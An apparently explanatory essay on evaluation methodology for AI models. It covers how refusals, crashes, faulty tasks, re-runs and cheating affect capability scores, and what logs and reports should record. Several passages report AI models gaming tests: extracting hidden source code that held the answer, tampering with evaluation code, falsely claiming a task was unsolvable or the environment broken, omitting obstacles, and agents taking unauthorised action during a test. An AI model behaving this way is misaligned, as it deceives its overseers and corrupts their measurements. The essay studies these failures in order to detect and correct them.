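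METR classes ethical refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of further training would probably remove them. They also meet the rest of its definition, since willingness to do a task is separate from skill at it, and training that removes refusals on some tasks will usually remove them on others.

The same list includes false claims of inability, such as a model with web access replying that it can't use the internet, and "laziness", where a model does part of a task and suggests that someone else finish it. But METR classes giving up on each approach too easily as a tradeoff, because a more persistent model could waste effort on other tasks. For borderline cases, METR says that spurious failures of this behavioural kind should recur, mostly in the same direction, and that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct them.

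If a model is available only through its developer's servers, a refusal that holds up under pressure protects people and belongs in the risk assessment. But refusals should be measured separately from ability. A score that counts them as failures combines the model's ability with the strength of its safeguards, so readers can't tell how much danger would remain if the safeguards failed.

The procedure has four steps:

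1. On the development set, the evaluator fixes every spurious failure and works on the most important of the others. The evaluator can stop after dealing with all the major types, or after dealing with the top five if new types keep appearing.
2. On the test set, the evaluator again deals with spurious failures. The options are to fix the fault and run the task again, to patch it and let the model continue from that point, or to count the attempt as a success.
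3. Real failures on the test set stand. If that kind of failure also appeared on the development set, the evaluator should already have tried to fix it there, unless it fell outside the top five.
4. For every failed attempt on the test set, the evaluator writes down what happened and why the model failed, so that an outside reviewer can check the explanation against the transcript.

Keeping the sets separate prevents the evaluator from tuning the harness to the scored tasks. The written reasons make it harder to dismiss an inconvenient result with a one-word label.

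Counting refusals as successes can save a lot of work because it gives the highest score the model could have achieved. In the cyberattack example, that score is 35 out of 50, or 70%. If the developer considers anything below 80% safe, the evaluator doesn't need to find out what the model would have done on the refused tasks. The evaluator would have to investigate them if the limit were 50%.

METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure are natural groups.

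### METR's practice in 2025 and 2026

METR now summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators choose a harness and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then make six attempts at each test task, about 1,000 attempts in all. In theory this takes a day, but they often have to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. The page doesn't mention counting refusals as successes or writing an explanation for every failed attempt.

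METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes a well-justified re-run. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally run its evaluations again. METR's main results all date from after that notice. The reason for the re-run was a possible fault in the model version, which applied to every task, whether the model had passed or failed. The schedule was less satisfactory, because METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report only two days after the notice.

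METR also read many failed attempts by an earlier version of the model and found seven problematic tasks. Some assumed tools that the model didn't have, and others were ambiguous. Excluding them raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this "a highly biased procedure" because it had investigated only failures, and kept the lower figure as its main result. Leaving out the same tasks also raised GPT-5's time horizon by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

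### Which way may discretion move the score?

METR's guidelines say that an evaluator's discretion over which attempts to exclude or repeat "should not be used to decrease the total score". They treat a significantly lower score after re-runs as evidence of gaming. The evaluation tests whether the model's ability is no higher than some limit, so an evaluator who wants the model to pass benefits from a low score. The rule prevents that evaluator from using judgment calls to make a dangerous model look safe.

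Suppose a developer will release a model only if it completes fewer than 40% of 50 dangerous tasks. It completes 18, or 36%. The evaluator finds that refusals and a broken tool caused six of the failures, fixes the causes and repeats those tasks. Three succeed, which brings the total to 21, or 42%, over the limit. The evaluator then decides that four of the original successes looked lucky and repeats those as well. Two fail, so the total drops to 19, or 38%, and the developer can release the model. METR's rule permits the first round of re-runs but forbids the second, which reversed the verdict without any evidence of a fault.

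The rule reverses when a developer claims that a model is useful or well behaved. A score that is too high then makes a false claim look true, so evaluators must not use their discretion to raise it. Both versions of the rule follow from the principle that an evaluator's judgment calls may count only against the claim being tested.

Suppose a vendor claims that its agent completes at least 80% of 100 office tasks, but the agent completes 76. The vendor finds that the server was slow during 40 of the attempts, 30 of which succeeded, and repeats only the 10 that failed. If the tasks are equally hard and the slow server made no difference, about three quarters of the repeats will succeed, raising the score to 83 or 84 and making the vendor's claim appear true. If the vendor had repeated all 40 attempts, about 30 would have succeeded and the score would have stayed near 76.

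Repeating all 40 is acceptable even if the score rises, because the vendor isn't choosing between attempts. The restriction on direction applies to judgment calls, whereas a rule that covers every affected attempt, whatever its outcome, can move the score either way.

The same restriction applies to tests of behaviour. If a model takes a harmful action in 3 of 100 scenarios, its developer shouldn't rerun only those three on the grounds that they seem unrealistic when the other 97 are equally artificial.

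The same score, such as a time horizon, can often be used as an upper limit on risk in a safety report and as proof of progress in an advertisement. Generous re-runs can raise the score, which makes the risk estimate more cautious but also makes the advertised model look better. An evaluator who expects both uses should publish the score with and without the re-runs.

### When the model cheats

METR appears to break its own rule when it handles cheating. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible cheating, and human reviewers confirmed 14. METR re-scored those 14 as failures, which lowered the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

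The 2024 guidelines let evaluators correct false successes, but under stricter conditions, because an evaluator could lower the score by declaring many successes spurious. They recommend changing and repeating such a task only if it has a clear bug or if people now find it significantly easier than when METR first timed it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR re-scored only unambiguous cases of cheating and also reported the result with cheating counted as success. When it counted cheating as success and excluded the seven problematic tasks, the time horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. This is a strong defence of the re-scoring, because METR's conclusion holds even under the treatment least favourable to it.

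That defence failed for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June. METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
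| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Like a refusal, a cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. But excluding these attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been informative.

Read strictly, the rule on discretion would require METR to use the highest figure, but METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Following the rule can keep an evaluator from reporting a falsely reassuring number, but it doesn't make the number accurate when the data are poor.

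Some of METR's other choices also push the estimate down. One of its time-horizon paper's main authors explains that METR ignores failed attempts by the people whose times set the task lengths, because they often fail for irrelevant reasons. Counting those failures as evidence that a task takes longer would increase the measured task lengths, and so the models' time horizons. Ignoring them affects every model, so it matters little for comparisons between models, but it makes the figure less conservative as an upper limit.

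### Crashes and timeouts

METR always counts failures caused by bugs as spurious. Its examples include crashed runs, time limits mistakenly set too low, and security restrictions tighter than the evaluator intended. Retrying with the same prompt is usually right, whether the claim is about the model's danger or its usefulness, because a server failure gives no information about the model.

There are two exceptions. If the agent caused the crash, for instance by filling the disk with files, it counts as the agent's failure. If the evaluator wants to know what customers receive, an outage is part of the result.

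Timeouts are harder to classify. If the limit was wrong or the model had to wait for a busy server, the failure is spurious. If the model spent its time on unnecessary checks, METR would call it a tradeoff. Evaluators can test whether a limit matters by measuring how the score changes as the allowance grows. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, so a larger allowance would probably have made little difference. An evaluator who raises a limit has to raise it for every attempt.

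Frequent errors can also make evaluators careless. In August, METR (2026) said it had failed to notice heavy illicit use of its access to AI models partly because its staff had grown used to strange rate-limit and server errors during large evaluations, many of them spurious. An error message is therefore a poor reason to re-run a task until someone has found its cause.

The cause of the failure should be identifiable without looking at the score, as it is when a server returns an error code or a log records that a tool failed to start. An impression that the model was confused isn't enough, because an evaluator is much more likely to notice confusion after seeing a failure. A simple safeguard is to have software mark the affected attempts before grading, or to have someone who can't see the scores decide which ones to repeat.

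Even with the scores hidden, a problem such as a broken tool can be more common among failed attempts, because it ruins some that would otherwise have succeeded. The evaluator should still repeat every attempt in which the tool broke, including those that succeeded without it.

### Faulty tasks

Sometimes the task itself needs fixing. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research group leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 programming problems because they don't run reliably on its systems. Some need network access. OpenAI made similar exclusions when it tested GPT-5 on 477 problems, as did Anthropic when it tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Anthropic later fixed the problems it had left out and used all 500.

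Excluding tasks for technical reasons is fair if the evaluator chooses which tasks to exclude without regard to the results, but it makes comparisons between models with similar scores unreliable. A model that scores 75% on 477 problems could score anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on the full 500. Repairing the tasks, as Anthropic did, removes that uncertainty.

Errors in grading are more dangerous because they can make a wrong answer look right. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved. Auditing unsolved problems is an efficient way to find tests that reject correct work but a poor way to find tests that accept incorrect work, because a model will usually appear to have solved the problems with overly lenient tests.

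OpenAI examined SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests required details missing from the prompt, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks in every part of a 100-task benchmark. Eighty tasks are sound, and the model passes 48 of them. Ten have tests that reject every answer, so it passes none. Another ten have tests that accept every answer, so it passes all ten. The measured score is 58%. If the evaluator investigates only failures and repairs the first group of ten, the score rises to 64%, which is less accurate than the score before any repairs. Repairing both groups gives the correct 60%.

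Evaluators have to inspect successes as closely as failures, because a model may have succeeded by cheating. Every model covered by UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) attempted to cheat, and the institute reviews transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating its published capability estimates.

If reading every transcript is impractical, the evaluator can read equal random samples of the passes and the failures. Software can also look for suspicious successes. In an earlier review of 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks, UK AISI checked for transcripts so short that the model must have guessed the answer or the grading must have been broken, but found none.

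### Testing a version without safeguards

That earlier review did find a serious problem with refusals. One of the nine models, which UK AISI called B4, failed to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It often submitted a refusal as its answer, and the harness let it continue. Many of these transcripts ran to about 800 messages, and nearly all of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The harness had in effect retried the task hundreds of times, which gave no information about B4's ability. UK AISI concluded that B4 might have scored much higher if it had not refused.

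Instead of rewording the prompts, an evaluator in this position can send the same ones to a version of the model with fewer safeguards, if the developer has one. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on cybersecurity tasks with the fallback turned off, the classifiers prevented it from making any progress. That result showed only how well the classifiers worked. In June Anthropic described Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, as stronger at cybersecurity than any other model in the world.

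This approach avoids the main problem with reworded retries because every item keeps its original wording. It also measures ability and behaviour separately. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that a "helpful-only" version, without the usual training to refuse, was far from able to run an online influence campaign by itself, and that the fully trained, released model continued to refuse.

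Using a helpful-only version also avoids refusals that the model itself writes, but this version is trained differently from the released model, which might affect its skill. An evaluator can check this by giving both versions harmless tasks about as hard as the dangerous ones. If the two versions score about the same, the helpful-only version's score on the dangerous tasks is probably a good estimate of the released model's ability.

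Weaker safeguards also make testing riskier. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In such tests, the institute gives agents access to the open internet and disables some safety filters. These conditions may be needed to measure ability, but they require strict limits on what the agents can reach.

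The most serious objection is that many outside evaluators can't get such a version. Vals AI, for example, had to test Fable 5 instead of Mythos 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions.

Access can also come with conditions. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably one with fewer safeguards, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response to their review, and warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes standard levels of access, partly because developers and evaluators describe access inconsistently. Standard levels would help readers see whether a low score came from a restricted version.

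Evaluators without access to a model's unrestricted version can still report the range of possible scores, or ask the developer to run their tasks on that version, which requires revealing the tasks and trusting the developer's results. If an evaluator rewords a refused prompt and the model then completes the task, that proves the model has the ability. But if the model refuses every wording, the evaluator has learned nothing about its ability, so rewording can set a lower limit on ability but not an upper one.

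### What the EU's code of practice asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers the same issues. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, applies to the most advanced models. It calls on developers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and to minimise the risk of underestimating a model. They have to try at least as hard as the people who might misuse it. Evaluators can use this standard to decide when they have done enough, although they still have to judge how skilled and well funded those people might be.

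The code also sets out what evaluation teams should receive:

- access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists
- enough computing power for re-runs
- engineering support to find and fix software bugs or refusals that might make a model look less capable than it is
- enough time, with at least 20 business days suggested as appropriate for most risks and methods

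METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks, about half of that.

Independent outside evaluators should receive the same support, which would largely answer the objection about access. But the code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the developer searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified.

Like METR's guidelines, the code mainly addresses scores that are too low. It mentions refusals and bugs that reduce capability estimates, but covers cheating and lenient grading only under its general requirement for scientific rigour. That emphasis makes sense when the aim is to set an upper limit on danger. For safeguards, where the risk is a falsely good result, the code requires separate tests, including tests under deliberate attack. A developer that follows it should therefore have separate results for the model's capabilities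 and the strength of its safeguards.

Developers' public reports give some idea of how hard they tried. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed with the code's requirements. The methods it lists include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 scores in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

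## What should be logged and reported?

Unless the evaluator changes the settings, the evaluation software determines what happens to a refusal. For example, when a safety filter blocks a request, UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, records the stop reason "content_filter" and continues. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the attempt then goes to scoring, where it typically gets a zero that looks the same as a genuine failure. An evaluator who hasn't thought about refusals will therefore publish a strict score without knowing it.

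### How Inspect's settings change the score

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| retry_refusals | Off in one built-in agent, three retries in another | Sends a blocked request again |
| fail_on_refusal | Off | Turns a block into an error |
| retry_on_error | Off | Runs the whole attempt again after an error |
| score_on_error | Off | Scores whatever the model had done before the error |
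| fallback_models | Off | Has another model answer blocked requests |

These settings can produce all three scores for Model A, which answered 150 of 200 items, got 120 right and refused 50. Suppose a filter caused all 50 refusals. By default, Inspect reports 60%. With fail_on_refusal switched on, each refusal becomes an error, and Inspect leaves errors out of the average, so the score rises to 80%. The evaluator also has to set Inspect to continue after errors, because normally the first one stops the run. Adding score_on_error counts the 50 items as failures, assuming the unfinished work gets no credit, and the score returns to 60%. If a fallback gets 30 of the 50 right, the score is 75%. Readers can't tell which settings produced a score if the report gives only the score and the name of the software.

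UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* explains that the retry_refusals setting exists because a request close to a filter's boundary may get through on a second try. Inspect's standard agent, react, doesn't retry refusals, but another built-in agent, deepagent, retries up to three times. If a filter blocks a one-step task half the time, react will record a refusal in 50% of attempts and deepagent in about 6% (0.5^4). Someone comparing the two agents could mistake this gap for a difference in how the model behaves.

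A block ends react's attempt, but when the model refuses in its own words without calling a tool, react responds as it does to any reply without a tool call. It automatically tells the model to proceed to the next step "using your best judgement" or submit its answer. This message is meant for models that forget to call a tool, and it works well for them, but it also pressures a model that has just refused. If the model then complies, the transcript contains the refusal but the score doesn't reflect it.

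Sample code can matter as much as the defaults. The react agent normally allows one submission, but an example on the same page allows three. Anyone who copies the example lets the model try again when a submission is marked wrong against the answer key. The result isn't a standard pass@3 score, because later tries build on earlier ones.

UK AISI's *Handling Errors* recommends caution with retry_on_error, which re-runs crashed items and is off by default according to UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry*. Inspect records the errors but scores only the final attempt, so if a bug affects only some kinds of item, those items get extra chances to succeed. UK AISI therefore advises evaluators to check whether retried items have significantly different results from the rest. A difference wouldn't prove that the retries caused it, since the items that crash may have been easier or harder to begin with,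 but it would show which items to examine. If fail_on_refusal is also on, Inspect re-runs refused attempts too, even though retry_on_error is meant for broken connections.

When a fallback model answers, Inspect records both the model the evaluator requested and the model that responded. It also counts the requests the fallback served, but this count can exceed the number of refusals because, after one block, Anthropic's system may send later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback even though no filter blocked them.

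The fallback record also lacks the policy category that triggered the block, such as "bio" or "cyber", because Anthropic's interface reports a category only if the response ends in a refusal. To find the category, the evaluator has to send those items again with the fallback off and log that as a separate run. Inspect ignores the fallback setting and gives a warning on the cloud services Bedrock, Vertex and Azure, and in batch mode, so the same command can produce a blended score on one service and a strict score on another.

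UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* lists Inspect's standard labels for why a result is missing or failed, including "refusal", "no_response", "invalid_response_format" and "grader_failed". The last applies when a second model grades the answer and returns an unusable verdict. Inspect leaves those cases out of the average but counts unreadable output from the tested model as wrong. This distinction is sensible because a broken grader provides no evidence about the tested model.

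But the labels are optional, and averaging can remove them. If a model answers an item correctly on one attempt and the grader fails on another, Inspect by default gives the item full marks and reports no unscored items. Evaluators should count non-answers from the individual attempts, before averaging. They should count timeouts the same way. According to UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, an older page, attempts that reach a limit on time, messages or tokens are still scored, nearly always as incorrect.

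Other tools can also lose refusals. By default, Pydantic AI, a library for building agents, raises an error for a blocked response only when the response is empty. If the response contains partial text or a refusal message, the library passes it through as ordinary output unless the developer opts into a stricter check, according to Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error*. A bias audit built on the library could then score "I cannot help with that" as an inoffensive answer.

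LangSmith, a testing platform from LangChain, can skip logging runs that end in errors and then re-run them. LangChain's *How to retry failed runs in experiments (Python only)* describes this for rate limits and network problems, where losing the failed run does little harm. But if the software turns a refusal into an error, as Claude Code did for the anonymous tester of Fable 5, the experiment's record will lack the original refusal.

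### One row per attempt

An evaluator can avoid most of these losses by keeping a log with one row for every attempt, including attempts that don't count. Suppose the anonymous tester had tried the RNA question three times. Prompt A is the original wording, and prompt B adds a sentence saying the question comes from a school exam.

| Retry | Item | Prompt | Model version | Harness | Outcome | Stop reason | Served by | Reason for retry |
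|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | RNA question | A | Fable 5, 12 June | v1.0, fallback off | Classifier refusal | Content filter (bio) | None | None |
| 1 | RNA question | B | Fable 5, 12 June | v1.0, fallback off | Classifier refusal | Content filter (bio) | None | Reworded after refusal |
| 2 | RNA question | B | Fable 5, 12 June | v1.0, fallback on | Correct answer | Normal end | Opus 4.8 | Fallback turned on after refusal |

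If the tester kept only the last attempt and left out the serving model, the record would state that Fable 5 answered the question correctly. The full log shows that Fable 5 never answered it. It also contains what readers need for each of the usual statistics:

- First-attempt refusal rate: the item counts as refused.
- Strict score: the item counts as a failure.
- Answered-only score: the item drops out.
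- Blended score: the item counts as correct, thanks to Opus 4.8.
- Effect of rewording: none on this item, because the filter blocked prompt B as well.

The outcome column contains two refusals, but Fable 5's filter blocked all three requests, since Opus 4.8 would not have handled them otherwise. An analyst has to read the outcome and the serving model together to see this. The log doesn't show whether Fable 5 can produce the correct answer, or how prompt B would affect items that the model answers under prompt A.

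The stop reason needs its own column, separate from the outcome, because a response can stop early and still contain a readable answer. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) classified all 11,528 responses in a study of eight models before scoring any of them, and for this reason it didn't make "cut off" an outcome. One model, Hermes, gave malformed output on 54.3% of the calls meant to produce a score, and 32.4% of its responses hit the token limit. With both columns, an evaluator can count how many of the malformed responses were also cut off, since a higher limit might fix those.

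The prompt column should contain, or point to, the full text that the model received. This can be hard to obtain. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the benchmark, the agent software and the model's provider may each add instructions, so saving only the benchmark's question would omit the rest. It also recommends logging what the grader received, its scoring instructions and its decision, since a faulty grader can make a good attempt look like a failure.

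The date belongs with the model version because a provider can retrain a filter without renaming the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

### Why the model's own account isn't enough

The harness should fill in as much of the log as possible from what it observed, such as error codes, tool output and the provider's stop reason, because a model's explanation of what went wrong can be mistaken or incomplete.

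Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe unexpectedly low scores on 40 cybersecurity challenges. They read some transcripts and found that agents had declined steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, indirect refusal, and persistent refusal with no attempt.

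While checking the results, the researchers noticed that some models abandoned the task and claimed that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. They expanded the definition of indirect refusal to cover this. An evaluator who believed such a claim might have logged a crash and rerun the task, or dropped the task as faulty. The tool output can help check the claim. If the model reports a broken environment but every command it ran worked, the claim is probably false.

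The automatic classifier agreed with the human labels on 99% of transcripts across the four categories. This is encouraging, but a single researcher wrote the labels, and the definition of indirect refusal changed during the process. Evaluators who use such a classifier should keep the transcripts so they can reclassify old attempts if a definition changes.

Models can also leave out problems they ran into. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. If a model's final message doesn't mention a missing file, an evaluator who reads nothing else might mistake a fault in the test for a lack of ability. The harness would have a record of the failed attempt to open the file.

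A refusal in the model's own words has no special code, so the log should record which person or judge model classified it as a refusal. The log should also keep the model's written reasoning, which may reveal an intention to underperform that doesn't show in the final answer. This reasoning can help interpret the attempt, but it shouldn't overwrite what the harness recorded.

Some agents have tampered with evaluation code to make it report success, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Evaluators should therefore store the log where the tested agent can't edit it.

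### Rules fixed before the run

Even a complete log of what an evaluator did doesn't show whether they chose the rules after seeing the results. Vaccaro proposes a template for *preregistration*, a public, dated plan that researchers file before collecting data. Researchers list the exact model version, the settings, the limits on retries and every prompt word for word. They also state how they will treat refused, filtered and malformed responses, and confirm that they haven't started collecting data.

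Under the template, researchers also disclose how many wordings they tried before writing the plan, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Someone who tried fifteen wordings before choosing one may have done nothing wrong, but readers should know about it. Researchers can still explore after the main test if they label that work as exploratory, and they can depart from the plan if they disclose and justify the change.

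A researcher could still try hundreds of prompts in private, register the one that worked, and report a single pilot. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie but argues that a public record makes lying riskier, which is probably true where researchers also share their raw outputs. The template is more useful to honest researchers, who may not notice how many decisions they have made after seeing the results.

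The early paper that warned about "prompt hacking" questioned whether preregistration was worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. It argued that high costs are what make a researcher's commitment to one design meaningful. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need the commitment more, because nothing else discourages people from running them until one works. The reply is persuasive for a published claim about how models behave, but a developer checking whether last night's software update broke anything doesn't need a public plan.

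An organisation that tests every new model can write one rule for handling refusals and failed tasks and reuse it. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) applied a one-sentence rule to 27 systems in *Mizan*, a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic. They retried temporary faults, scored consistent refusals as failures, and reported those refusals separately.

Reporting refusals separately showed that one version of a leading model refused harmless questions about the meaning of everyday Iraqi words, treating them as policy violations, but answered all the questions in standard Arabic. If each refusal had been recorded only as a zero, the model would have seemed not to know the words and to need more training in the dialect, when the likelier remedy was to adjust its safeguards.

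After an empty reply, the software in *Mizan* tries up to twice more, with a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 2,048. The larger limit can help a model that used all its tokens on reasoning, but it is debatable because that model then gets four times as many tokens as one that wrote a poor answer within the first limit. Giving every attempt 8,192 tokens would remove the difference but cost more. Alseelawi and Aljumaily publish the rule and log each recovery, so readers can judge how much the larger limit matters.

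*TAF-MED* (2026), a study of whether models keep refusing unsafe medical requests over several turns, is stricter. It allowed retries only for technical failures defined beforehand, and each retry used the same inputs and settings. It never replaced a response because of its content. The main analysis included responses that hit the length limit, and the researchers then repeated it without them.

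### What published standards ask for

Recent guidance is much clearer about keeping records than about counting refusals. One of the fullest guides is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The guide tells evaluators to keep full logs, including the grader's, and to record the model version, the provider and whether safeguards were on. For each prompt change, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should also label every run as debugging, development or final test.

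The guide accepts that evaluators may reword prompts to reduce refusals when measuring the upper limit of a model's ability. Like METR, it recommends doing this on items not used for the final score. When evaluators find a fault, they should document it and consider whether to re-run the affected part.

It doesn't say whether a refusal counts as a failure, require a refusal rate, or limit retries. It also has no equivalent of AAPOR's requirement that survey researchers specify which response rate they mean. This is partly because its scope excludes tests of refusals, tests of models' tendencies and the interpretation of results. But refusals also affect the ability tests it covers, so two evaluators could follow all its advice and publish scores of 60% and 80% for the same model.

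The network built on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST calls the practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary, so a report that cites the draft still needs to state the counting rule.

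*Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) recommends that social scientists publish failures so that other teams don't repeat them. Its minimum list for reporting is the model, the date, the means of access, the settings and the complete prompts. It also suggests describing earlier versions of the prompts in an appendix. The list doesn't include counts of refusals and retries, so a paper could report everything on it without revealing that the model declined, say, a third of the questions.

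Medical guidelines also concentrate on identifying the model. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* describes TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for studies of language models, as covering the model's name, version, training date, architecture, fine-tuning and alignment. Those details don't include how often the model failed to answer. The review also suggests extending CONSORT-AI, a guideline for clinical trials of AI, so that reports name the types of error specific to generative AI. Refusals would be an obvious type to include.

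*Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies and found that five reported only part of their prompts and three reported nothing about prompt design. Only one mentioned a reporting guideline for language models. Journals could check papers against a short checklist of reporting requirements before publication. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, already grades developers' reports by giving each criterion a full point, half a point or nothing. Editors could grade the reporting of refusals in the same way, giving half a point to a paper that states the number of refusals but not the rule for counting them.

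### Cost, clutter and the single number

Logs take up little storage. A million tokens of English text is roughly 4 megabytes, so 1,000 attempts of that length would need about 4 gigabytes. The software also records most of the fields automatically.

Reading the logs is the main expense. Dubois and colleagues checked their classifier against human labels on a quarter of their data, which is a lot of work for a small team. Kirgis and colleagues argue, however, that analysing logs costs far less than running more evaluations and can reveal things that no number of extra scores would. When they checked an airline customer-service benchmark, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had hidden nearly half of the agents' measured reliability. Teams with little money can have software count the coded refusals and errors, then read a random sample of the rest.

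An evaluator can keep every transcript without publishing them all. Published transcripts can expose answers to test questions, which future models may find online, or dangerous information that a model produced during a safety test. When that is a risk, the evaluator can publish the table of attempts without the prompts and replies, and let reviewers see the transcripts privately. METR's written reasons for failed runs serve a similar purpose for outside reviewers.

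Printing every retry in a paper's main text clutters it. Most readers need the counting rule, the number of refusals and the number of retries, which fit into two or three sentences. The other details can go in an appendix or a data file.

Refusals can be worth breaking down even when the overall rate is low. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused about 16 times in 3,600 responses, but 14 of those refusals were in Zulu or Swahili. They barely change the model's overall score, but a developer of a health service for Zulu speakers would want to know about them. The two-part bias audit requires the same kind of breakdown.

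Breaking down refusals by type of question can also expose a problem with the test. In the study of AI preferences, when questions asked models for an exact exchange rate between two outcomes, 8.6% of responses were refusals and only 71.9% were valid. When questions used descriptions instead of numbers, 92.3% of responses were valid. A researcher who saw only the overall average wouldn't know which format to fix.

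People who choose models want a single score, and leaderboards need one to sort by. Reporting one is fine if its label states the scoring rule and the refusal rate appears beside it. Vals AI's two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA gave the model very different ranks, so readers need to know which rule produced a score. If a model refuses one item in a thousand, a footnote is enough.

### An example of a report

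Model A's results might read like this:

> We tested Model A (version 2.1, accessed 3–5 November 2026) once on each of 200 items, using one prompt and version 1.4 of our harness. It answered 150 items and got 120 right. The provider's safety filter blocked 46 items, and the model declined 4 in its own words. Its score is 60% if refusals count as failures and 80% on the items it answered. If it had answered everything, it could have scored between 60% and 85%. In a separate run, Model F answered the 50 refused items and got 30 right, for a blended score of 75% across the two models. Server errors interrupted six attempts, and we repeated each one once with the same prompt, as our published plan specified. Before the test, we tried four wordings on 20 other items and kept the one that caused the fewest formatting errors. After the test, as an exploratory check, we reworded the 50 refused prompts,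 and Model A answered 18. We did not count those answers in any score. The plan, the prompts and a log of all 386 attempts, including the 80 from the pilot, are available online.
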